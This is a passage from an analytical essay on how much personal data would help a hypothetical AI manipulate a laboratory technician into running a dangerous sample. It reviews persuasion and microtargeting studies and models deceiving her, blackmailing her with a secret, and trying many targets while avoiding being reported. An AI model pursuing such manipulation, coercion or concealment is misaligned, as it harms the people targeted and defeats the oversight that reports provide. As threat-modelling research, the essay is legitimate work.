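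In the model, even a perfectly informed persuader can get a cautious technician to repeat the run only 37.5% of the time, because she knows how often the alarm is false. This limit disappears if the system can secretly change the alarm's rule, at least until she notices that the alarm has become less reliable. A system that means to deceive her may therefore gain more from her ignorance of how the alarm works than from knowing her threshold.

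### When asking gains nothing

A system that doesn't know the technicians' thresholds could ask about them. For example, it could offer an alarm set at 0.4 to those who say they are easily convinced and one set at 0.8 to those who say they are cautious.

Whether they answer honestly depends on what they gain. Suppose a technician with threshold t gains 1 − t by repeating a spoilt run and loses t by repeating a good one. If she believes the run has a chance b of being spoilt, she expects to gain b − t from repeating it, so she repeats it only when b is at least t.

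An easily convinced technician who answers honestly gets an alarm that only just persuades her, so she expects to gain 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If she claims to be cautious, she gets a more reliable alarm, which rings 37.5% of the time. She gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average when it rings, or 0.15 overall. So she claims to be cautious, everyone gets the same alarm, and the chance of action returns to 0.375.

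No other pair of alarms gets around this. Let L and H be the probabilities that easily convinced and cautious technicians repeat the run. Cautious technicians act only when at least 80% of the runs they repeat are spoilt, so an easily convinced one who pretended to be cautious could expect to gain at least 0.4H. If she answers honestly, she can expect at most 0.3 − 0.4L, because only 30% of runs are spoilt. She will answer honestly only if:

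0.3 − 0.4L ≥ 0.4H

Rearranging gives (L + H)/2 ≤ 0.375, which is what the best single alarm already achieves.

Anton Kolotilin and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2017. In their model, the receiver chooses between two actions, and the benefit of acting depends linearly on the facts and on her private type, in this case her threshold. Her type is unrelated to the facts, so knowing that a technician is cautious doesn't help predict whether the run was spoilt. She understands the sender's rule, and the sender sticks to it. Under these conditions, a sender who asks for the receiver's type and tailors the information to the answer can achieve only what a single rule for everyone could.

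The result can fail if she has more than two options or if cautious technicians tend to work on more reliable machines. It also assumes that people see how the system will use their answers. In the MindGames experiments, human targets were more forthcoming than a program that never volunteered anything. Plenty of people will also tell a chatbot what worries them without thinking about strategy.

A system that learned the technician's threshold from her emails wouldn't need an honest answer from her, so it could achieve the higher figure of 0.5625. If she is on her guard, data gathered without her cooperation may therefore be more useful to the system than anything she tells it. But an alarm fitted exactly to her threshold leaves her no better off on average than if she had never heard it. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) studies a related model in which paying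 attention takes effort. If listening to the alarm took even a little effort, she would have a reason to stop, so the system would have to make the alarm useful enough to keep her attention.

### How much messages differ on average

Both models leave open how much real people differ. One side of the comparison is how much better some messages are than others for people in general. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had one testing platform's complete archive, so the results didn't depend on which experiments were published. They found that it was hard to predict which advertisements would persuade people, so campaigns gained by testing them first.

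Broad types of message seem to differ less. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's arguments. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, which means that the choice explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses. The effect to expect in a new study usually ranged from negative to positive, so the option that was better on average could easily be worse next time. This remained true when the researchers specified several conditions under which an option was supposed to work.

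The two findings are compatible, since one story can be much more persuasive than another even if stories as a group aren't much more persuasive than statistics. In the technician's case, they suggest that knowing general rules of persuasion is less useful than testing particular messages on similar people. A superintelligence might predict the results of such tests much better than campaigns can, but it would need a way to check its predictions.

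Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people expect too much of personalization and pay too little attention to the differences between advertisements. He thinks campaign staff misjudge these differences because they can't set aside their own reactions, and the voters they need to win over are unlike them.

### Choosing ads for particular voters

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared personalized messages with the best general message, and they published the results in 2023. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either saw an advertisement about a policy or read only basic information about it. The policy was either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model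 that predicted which message would work best on people with particular characteristics.

In the second phase, the researchers divided more than 5,000 new participants into four groups. One group saw a random advertisement, another saw the one that had done best overall, and each person in a third saw the one the model chose for them. A control group got only the basic information. The model's choices were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement.

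That is a much larger advantage than the first example in the tailoring model would suggest. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman 2023), a review of the research, adds that there were 26 messages and that the targeted ones had an effect 200% greater than a randomly chosen one. If the random message has an effect of 1, the targeted message has an effect of 3, and the best single message has an effect of about 1.8. So the best single message gained 0.8 over the random one, and targeting gained a further 1.2. These figures are rough, but they seem closer to the model with large personal differences than to the model with small differences.

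But the differences seem to be mainly between groups. Targeting messages by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, worked as well as targeting by up to four. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they hadn't found much evidence for the "micro" part of microtargeting. If the technician's case is similar, knowing her job might provide most of the available benefit, and the system would need to know little about her as an individual.

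Another explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect finer differences. Dividing 23,000 people among 26 messages leaves about 900 for each message, before setting aside a control group. Dividing those 900 again by party, age, sex and moral outlook leaves very few people of any one type. The design also can't show what is unique to one person, since that would require trying many messages on the same person.

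The advantage of targeting also varied a good deal between the two policies. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted messages on the immigration bill were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, which suggests a much smaller advantage on basic income. In a second experiment, which chose among messages on several issues for each person, targeting did no better than the best single message. Training a model to target messages takes a lot of feedback. A campaign rarely finds out how a particular person voted, whereas a shop can see whether somebody bought its product. A system trying to get technicians to run samples would at least see whether they ran them.

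In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) tried something similar with five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 presidential election. He showed some participants a random advertisement, trained a model on their responses and used it to choose advertisements for others. Targeting shifted the views of people who supported neither party by 8.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on partisans. This is in tension with Kalla and Broockman's finding that independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. Independents may respond no more than others to ordinary campaigning but vary more in which messages persuade them, though neither paper tested this.

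### Matching messages to motives

Psychologists have mostly studied a narrower kind of tailoring, in which a message appeals to something the recipient wants or values. Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experimental tests of this method in a 2022 meta-analysis. On average, messages that matched people's motives were more persuasive than those that didn't.

Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can make tailoring look more useful than it is. Suppose an appeal to safety moves cautious people by 6 points and ambitious people by 2, while an appeal to career prospects does the reverse. A matched message beats a mismatched one by 4 points. But sending everyone the safety appeal would move an evenly split audience by 4 points on average, so perfect matching gains only 2 points over not matching.

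Druckman describes an experiment that is particularly relevant to the technician because it didn't rely on fixed traits. The researchers prompted Republicans to care about accuracy, their party identity or acting on their values, then showed them a message on climate change that appealed to one of these motives. People prompted to care about accuracy responded best to a message about the scientific consensus, for example, and those prompted to act on their values responded best to one about the purity of nature. If a short prompt can change which message works, a file compiled last year may be a poor guide to what would persuade the technician this afternoon. A system talking to her could also try to create the motive it wants to appeal to.

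Matching messages to people often fails, and a wrong match can reduce support. Druckman reports that advertisements in Spanish increased support for candidates among bilingual voters and reduced it among people who spoke only English. LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2025) describes similar results for climate messages chosen for each individual. Messages people were likely to dislike reduced support for climate protection more than messages they were likely to like increased it. The chosen messages worked better than a broad appeal only among people who already supported climate protection.

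An appeal tailored to the wrong motive can backfire, so a system that is unsure what moves the technician may do better with a general appeal, as in the earlier work order example. A technician who dislikes an appeal may also report it, which a voter has little reason to do.

### Ads matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested whether matching ads to people's personalities affected what they bought. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had "liked". An earlier database of personality tests had shown that people who liked the television series *Stargate* tended to be introverted and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

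The first campaign reached about 3.1 million women with advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for introverts and others for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app to about 84,000 people, with advertisements written for people who were high or low in openness to new experience. In both campaigns, people saw either the advertisement for their own type or the one for the opposite type. The table shows how many bought something or installed the app.

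| Audience | Shown the ad for their own type | Shown the ad for the opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, purchases per million | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts, purchases per million | 144 | 114 |
| Low openness, installs per 10,000 | 96 | 41 |
| High openness, installs per 10,000 | 48 | 54 |

In the beauty campaign, women who saw a matched advertisement were 54% more likely to buy something, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching had no effect on clicks. In the app campaign, matched advertisements raised installs by 31%.

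Matching advertisements to personality looks less effective when compared with sending everyone the best single advertisement. Introverts and extraverts both bought at fairly high rates after seeing the introverted beauty advertisement. If half the audience were introverts, sending that one to everybody would produce about 136 purchases per million, against 151 with perfect matching, so matching would add about 11%. For the crossword app, matching seems to have added nothing. The advertisement for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one with both audiences, and the difference among people high in openness was not significant.

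A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to about 534,000 people whose likes suggested they were mostly introverted. A message offering a way to wind down after a hard day produced about 15% more installs than the company's usual one, which promised "intense action". Everyone got one of these two messages, so the campaign was closer to tailoring a message to a group than to each person.

Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like. Someone's full online history should give a more accurate picture. But they chose likes associated with extreme personalities, and most people are closer to the middle.

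A more serious problem with the design is that Facebook didn't assign people to advertisements at random, as Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) point out in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Its software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, and the same person might see both versions. If a few extraverts click on the extraverted advertisement early in the campaign, the software may then show it to similar people, including some who would have bought from the retailer anyway. Part of the advertisement's apparent success would then come from who saw it. For this to explain all the results, the software would have had to give matched advertisements the same advantage in campaigns for quite different products, which is possible but makes the explanation less convincing.

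Warning people about this kind of targeting may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with political advertisements matched to personality, and the matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. A message suited to an introvert doesn't reveal that anybody has been studying her, as a mention of the technician's missed promotion would.

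Personality targeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used Facebook data to target political advertisements, including some for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the firm had obtained data by falsely telling people who took a personality quiz that it wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information. The UK Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that it may have exaggerated how much data it held. Both regulators investigated how the firm handled personal data, and neither tested whether its advertisements changed anyone's vote.

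## What personal data adds when an AI does the persuading

Advertisers mostly use personal data to choose among prewritten messages. A chatbot can write a new message for each person and adjust it after every reply, so it might use the same data much more effectively. Researchers test this by giving one system personal data about only some of the people it tries to persuade, then comparing how much the two groups change their views.

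### The largest comparison

The largest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which the journal *Science* published that December. It covered 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then used what they knew about each person in three ways:

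- They added the person's rating and written reasons to the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained some models further on persuasive past conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, reasons and nine other facts. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same facts which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade the person most. The chatbot then sent that reply.

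On average, personal data made the chatbots more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data improved on that by about a twentieth. Several other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of the three methods | 0.43 |
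| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The last two rows show the effect of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from general text. Post-training helped less with commercial models such as GPT-4.5, where using a reward model added about 0.63 points on average, which is not clearly more than personal data added.

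Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, knowing about a person beforehand added about as much to a chatbot's persuasiveness as one and a half extra claims about the topic.

Telling the chatbot to pay attention to the person didn't help either. In one condition, it was instructed to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing. In another, it was instructed to connect its argument with the person's moral values. Both worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This counts somewhat against the idea that a persuader should first get to know its target. However, the conversations had at most ten turns, so a chatbot that used some of them to listen had fewer left for arguments.

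The 0.43 points is an average, so the data could have had a similar effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people. The difference would matter if a system were trying to persuade one named technician.

### How little the chatbots knew

The gain may have been small partly because the data included little about each person. Age, party and education put people into groups, and the only individual detail was a short written explanation of one opinion. A similar file on the technician would contain her age, her qualifications and a sentence or two about unscheduled samples. It would not show that she missed a promotion or that she trusts the colleague at the next bench.

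Personal knowledge may also have been of little use for the task. Someone arguing about rail fares or immigration can use roughly the same facts with most people. But the MindGames experiments were designed so that the right message depended on the target's values, and seeing those values seemed to help o3. Getting the technician to break a rule might be more like MindGames than like arguing about rail fares.

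The reward model was also limited to replies that one chatbot had written under one set of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models write replies too similar to give it much choice. If 12 replies all make the same point, even a perfect understanding of the technician won't help in choosing between them.

The models are also old by now, the newest being from the spring of 2025. A stronger model might infer more from the same written explanation, but it might also need the explanation less, because it could work out the person's concerns from the conversation.

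### What people gave away in conversation

The chatbots without personal data still read everything participants wrote to them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that each person's answers change what a chatbot writes next. If someone says in her second message that a change to pensions would hurt her mother, the chatbot has learned something more useful than her age. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much it helps to start with a few facts when the persuader could learn others within minutes.

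In the version of the earlier tailoring model where people differ a lot, a file that predicts 10% of what is peculiar to each person's responses adds about 0.6 points for a persuader that would otherwise know nothing about them. But if the conversation already reveals half of what is peculiar to the person, and the file raises this only to 55% because much of what it contains has already come up, the file adds less than 0.2 points. Personal knowledge matters as much as before, but the persuader now gets most of it from the conversation.

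This might also help explain why targeting did so much better in Ben Tappin and colleagues' advertising experiment. Nobody can adjust an advertisement to a voter's objections while she watches it, so any tailoring has to come from data collected beforehand. The experiments differed in other ways too, which could also account for the gap.

Comparing conversation with a fixed message gives a rough upper limit on how much people's replies helped the chatbots persuade them. Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, about seven to eight times the gain from personal data. If the whole difference came from learning about the person, a conversation would be a far better source of that information than the file.

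But conversation also lets the AI make more factual claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI would need to make 10 to 12 extra claims to account for the whole difference. With most instructions, even the newer GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims in an entire conversation, so extra facts probably don't explain all of it. Some of the rest may come from answering the person's own objections, which does depend on what they have said. Some may come from people paying more attention when they have to reply.

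Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest with human experts, people exchanged about as many messages with the slowed-down AI as with the unrestricted one (6.4 turns against 6.5), but the unrestricted AI moved them 4.2 points more. Both versions could read what people wrote, so the difference must have come mostly from the AI's side of the conversation.

A cleaner test would keep the conversation but prevent the chatbot from adapting its arguments to the person's replies. For example, the chatbot could answer politely and at normal length but take its arguments from a conversation with somebody else. If it persuaded people nearly as well as an ordinary chatbot, their replies would be of little use to a persuader.

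An AI that has been told exactly what someone believes can still fail to persuade them. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they had named themselves. It reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted two months. But when Wardle and colleagues analysed the transcripts, they found a good deal of resistance among the people most invested in their theories. Some distrusted the chatbot even though it addressed their own beliefs, and dismissed it as naive for trusting official sources.

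### Earlier experiments with GPT-4

The best evidence that personal data can matter a lot comes from debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the main result of their 2025 study of 900 people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information.

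Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a human debater persuades 30 people in 100, so the odds are 30 to 70. Raising them by 81.2% makes them about 54 to 70, so GPT-4 would persuade about 44 in 100. That is a large advantage, especially since the information was basic demographic data, similar to what added half a point in the later research.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, since it sets an AI with personal data against a human without it. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. GPT-4 had a clear lead over humans only when it had the data, which suggests that the data helped. But a clear lead with the data and an unclear one without it don't establish a clear difference between the two conditions.

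The experiment was also too small to measure a modest gain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each of the experiment's comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, or about 150 per group. If people's final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between two groups of that size. They could easily miss a half-point gain, and when small experiments find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it.

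Other research on models from that period gave mixed results. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages that a language model had tailored to their recipients. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among the large ones in which tailoring added little to a strong general message. A 2025 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI-written messages in that paper changed people's attitudes, but that personalized messages did only modestly better than a well-written message for everyone.

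By contrast, Sandra Matz, who led the research on personality and Facebook advertising, reported with colleagues in 2024 that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. Their measures included how persuasive people found the message and how much they would pay for a product. Knowing someone's personality may help more with selling things than with changing political opinions, since people often buy a product for how it makes them feel and may have no settled view of it beforehand.

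Combining the early experiments doesn't resolve the disagreement. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants, and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The newer contest with expert humans has superseded that result. Only one of the seven experiments, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization, so the pooled figure can't show what personal data add.

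### When the data are wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested the effect of wrong data with real money. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some posts written for their own group, some for nobody in particular and some for a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see posts aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

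Personalization raised donations in the second experiment, while false personalization reduced them in the first. Neither effect was clear in both experiments, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The posts were limited to 280 characters, which left little room for tailoring, and all six competed for the same 10 cents.

The false profiles were also about as wrong as they could be. An outdated file on the technician would more likely have one detail wrong, such as naming a supervisor who has since left. That error could ruin the attempt if the message mentions the supervisor, but would be harmless otherwise. Getting a person's age group wrong rarely reveals that a message is false, but a mistake about her working life might.

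In the second experiment, the human writers were members of the public who wrote their personalized posts for people of their own age, gender, politics and religiosity. They had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible, and they presumably knew from experience what people like themselves care about. Yet the AI's posts raised more overall, though the absolute difference was small. Belonging to the reader's group apparently gave these writers no great advantage over a model that had only read about such groups. However, they were not professional fundraisers, and a friend of the technician would know her far better than someone who merely belonged to her age group.

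Meguellati and colleagues found that AI had a bigger advantage when it didn't tailor its messages. In their first experiment, with 400 people, an AI and human experts wrote advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. In the second, with 800 people, the advertisements used general appeals, such as citing an authority or suggesting that a product was scarce, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

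Each experiment compares an AI with human writers, so the results don't show whether general appeals work better than personal ones. The first experiment also tested only text, while the second included images. The results suggest that the AI was better than people at writing general advertisements and about as good at writing personal ones. A personalized advertisement could still have sold more than a general one. The researchers measured which version people preferred, not what they bought.

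### Reading a person's body

A system might also use data that people don't know they are giving. Wei and colleagues had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their stated opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received the readings after every reply, with instructions to guess the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the sensors.

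Participants found out about this only halfway through. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, the chatbot also shifted opinions 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale with the readings than without them. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without them.

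A difference of 0.57 points would be nearly 10 points on a 0–100 scale, more than 20 times the gain from personal data in the large British experiments. But with only 24 people, the estimate is very imprecise, and the confidence interval runs from 1 to about 18 points on the same scale.

A bigger problem is that the researchers gave the chatbot the readings and the instruction to adapt together. The instruction could have changed its style even if the readings were useless. When it had both, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the other conversations, and the conversations were slightly shorter. If people are more impressed by a chatbot that makes statements than by one that keeps asking questions, it could get the same benefit without the readings.

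A preliminary test suggests that the readings did affect what the chatbot wrote. Four researchers judged whether its replies showed signs of adapting to the person's emotions. They saw such signs in 99.6% of their judgements when the chatbot had both the readings and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction and 2.8% when it had only the readings. But they judged the style of the replies, not whether the replies persuaded anyone or matched what the person felt. To separate the two explanations, the main experiment would have needed a chatbot with the same instruction and made-up readings.

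If the effect is real, it matters for the technician because heart rate and pupil size reveal her present state, which a file compiled last year could not. She might also find the effect hard to notice. One participant who knew about the sensors still reported being unable to tell what the chatbot was doing with them. But the system would need access to a device she wears, and a laboratory is more likely to have her email than her heart rate data.

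### The Reddit experiment

The people in these experiments had all agreed to take part in research, even if some didn't know everything about it. But in April 2025, the moderators of Reddit's Change My View forum, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months posting AI-written replies without the members' knowledge or consent. For some of these replies, a language model first guessed the member's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts.

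In some ways this was a better test than a paid survey, because people were discussing opinions they had chosen to raise and didn't know anyone was studying them. But many were angry when they found out. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI posts, and that some AI accounts had claimed false identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. The researchers argued that the test would not have been realistic if people had known about it and that the subject was important enough to justify the secrecy.

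The researchers decided not to publish, so the results have never been peer reviewed. People who join a forum to have their minds changed are also unusually willing to be persuaded. The false identities complicate any conclusion about personal data, because a reader may have trusted an invented survivor for reasons unrelated to tailoring. The episode does show that someone can collect personal information from strangers' public posts and use it to argue with them for months before those people find out.

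### Five days with an AI that remembers

Most persuasion experiments last a few minutes, but an assistant can get to know someone over much longer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI kept summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's AI had a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, life events, habits and hobbies, which took a median of 26 minutes to complete. The control group's AI started afresh each day.

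This AI knew considerably more about its users than the chatbots in the political experiments did. People with a personalized AI were much more likely than the control group to say that it knew them, but they didn't feel closer to it. In a test of excessive trust, they also didn't accept more of its impossible suggestions for using a household object. All three groups felt closer to the AI as the days went by, whether or not it remembered anything.

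On the first day, the two groups with a personalized AI were less willing to follow its advice. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them too soon. But the AI with a memory had no memories stored yet, only the same instructions to personalize as the AI with the questionnaire, so the instructions may have put people off more than the data did. The gap narrowed over the five days, especially for the group whose AI had the questionnaire.

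Memory may have had one effect that would help a manipulator. People revealed slightly more to the AI that remembered them, and the amount they revealed grew faster than in the control group. If that holds up, knowing a little about the technician could help a system learn more. However, the researchers had not planned this test, and the difference in the average amount revealed just missed statistical significance.

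The AI's job was to give advice, and it had no position to argue for. The researchers had rewritten its instructions to stop it from heightening people's emotions, which a manipulator might do deliberately. They designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed much smaller ones. The experiment is therefore evidence that personalization doesn't automatically create trust, but it is weaker evidence that an AI with a goal couldn't use personal knowledge to gain trust.

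### Secrets and long acquaintance

Five days is still very short compared with the years the technician has known the colleague at the next bench. In that time the colleague has learned when the technician is tired, what she regrets and what she would never agree to, and the two have done each other favours. No experiment has compared an AI that has known someone for years with an equally capable one that has just met them, and it would be hard to separate the effect of what the first AI knows from the effect of the trust it has earned.

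No one has tested an AI adviser that has a person's secrets and tries to use them. Such a test would be very difficult to run ethically, because an ethics board would be very unlikely to let researchers find out about someone's debts or affairs and give an AI that information to pressure them with. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on AI advisers with hidden incentives, participants discussed a fictional everyday situation and were asked not to enter their names, addresses or other identifying details.

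This leaves out the facts that could matter most. Suppose a system has a hundred facts about the technician, and the only one that would affect whether she runs the sample is that she once signed off a safety test she hadn't done. An experimenter who collects the same nine facts about everyone would never learn this, because it isn't the kind of fact that everyone has. Most personal data could be nearly useless to a persuader, as the average gain of 0.43 points suggests, but the system might still be able to blackmail her with this one fact.

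## Whether the target must be one particular person

A system that wants to blackmail the technician has to find out her secret. But if it only needs a sample run and any laboratory will do, it can write to other laboratories until one agrees. How much a manipulator needs to know about individuals therefore depends on how many people could do what it wants and what happens when one of them refuses.

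### Frauds that choose their own victims

Email fraudsters rarely care whom they fool. In the best-known scam, a stranger claims to need help moving a fortune out of a country and asks anyone who agrees to help for some fees upfront. The stories are famously absurd, and Herley (2012) tried to explain why in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*. On a website that collects such emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. By then the story was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria".

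Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence that takes work. The scammer wastes the most work on people who write back for weeks and then realise what is happening. A ridiculous story puts them off at the start. The few who still answer are unusually credulous, and the scammer has found them without first learning anything about them.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a scammer sends the same number of emails with either story, and each victim pays $2,000.

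| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 6 |
| Profit if each reply takes $30 of work | −$10,000 | $9,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $1 of work | $19,000 | $11,900 |

With the absurd story, the scammer loses four paying victims but avoids nearly 900 pointless correspondences. Avoiding them hardly matters in the bottom row, which roughly describes an AI that can write all the replies itself. Herley accepts that an attacker whose attempts cost nothing has no reason to leave anyone out.

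If attempts do cost something, approaching everyone pays only when

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would fall for the scam, G is the net gain from each of them and C is the cost of a failed attempt. If 1% of people would fall for it, each success has to be worth more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the attacker has to guess who the likely victims are, and the returns drop quickly as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the attacker can pick out the victim 90% of the time when comparing one victim with one non-victim. When one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy catches about 8.2% of the population. When one in a hundred is, it catches 0.34%, or 24 times fewer.

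The difficulty of recognising rare victims partly supports the critics who think manipulation needs local knowledge. An attacker learns to recognise victims by finding many of them, which is hardest when they are rare. Herley doubts that anybody can build an accurate test for very rare victims without examples to learn from. A superintelligence looking for the one technician in ten thousand who would release a dangerous sample might reason better than a scammer, but it would have just as few examples.

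Herley's model also implies that people are safer when they are vulnerable to different tricks. If the same victims are split into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different trick, the attacker in his example catches one-seventeenth as many. Even if everyone were easy to fool in some way, most would still escape, because finding the right trick for each person would cost the attacker more than it earned.

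Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy the Nigerian story because it is well known and costs little to use, while a small number of more believable emails make most of the money. If so, the story's absurdity isn't a clever filter. The objection doesn't affect the more general claim in Herley (2016), *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, that people who attack ordinary internet users for profit need either methods that scale cheaply or an efficient way to find victims.

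Herley assumes that the attacker runs almost no risk of being caught. This may be reasonable for a scammer in another country, but if a superintelligence has to stay hidden, one person raising the alarm could ruin its whole plan. Failed attempts would then be dangerous for it, even if it had time to spare.

### How many tries before somebody reports it

Suppose a general approach persuades 2% of the people who receive it. It then has a 98% chance of failing on one named technician. But if the system can try 50 people, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

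Now suppose that each person who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, and that a single report ends the attempt. Every approach then leads to agreement, a report or silence, and after silence the system tries somebody else. If p is the chance that a person agrees and r is the chance that a refusal leads to a report, then with an unlimited supply of people:

chance of success before discovery = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

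With p at 2% and r at 10%, the chance of success before discovery is 0.02 / 0.118, or about 17%. Access to a million more technicians wouldn't help, because on average the attempt ends after eight or nine of them. If personal knowledge raised the success rate to 10% per person, that chance would rise to about 53%.

| Share of refusals reported | General approach (2% agree) | Tailored approach (10% agree) |
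|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% |
| 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 50% | 4% | 18% |
| All | 2% | 10% |

If nobody ever reports anything and the system never runs out of people to try, personal knowledge only saves it time. If every refusal leads to a report, the system gets a single attempt, and tailoring makes that attempt five times as likely to succeed. With only five possible helpers and no reporting, the general approach succeeds about 10% of the time and the tailored one about 41%. With 50, the figures are 64% and over 99%. Personal knowledge is most valuable to a manipulator that has few people to try or whose failures get noticed.

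The system could also try to reduce the share of refusals that people report. Cutting that share from 10% to about 1.8% would help it as much as raising the success rate from 2% to 10%. An ordinary-looking work order is less likely to be reported, because a technician who ignores one probably won't suspect a plot.

Assuming that people's answers are independent may overstate the system's chances. The 2% could instead be the chance that the message works on everybody, with a 98% chance that it works on nobody. Sending it to 50 people would then be no more likely to succeed than sending it to one. Real messages are probably somewhere in between, since people who share a profession and its training will tend to notice the same flaws.

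### What phishing trials found

Phishing emails try to get people to click a malicious link. Trials with harmless versions measure people's behavior, and some show how much personal details help.

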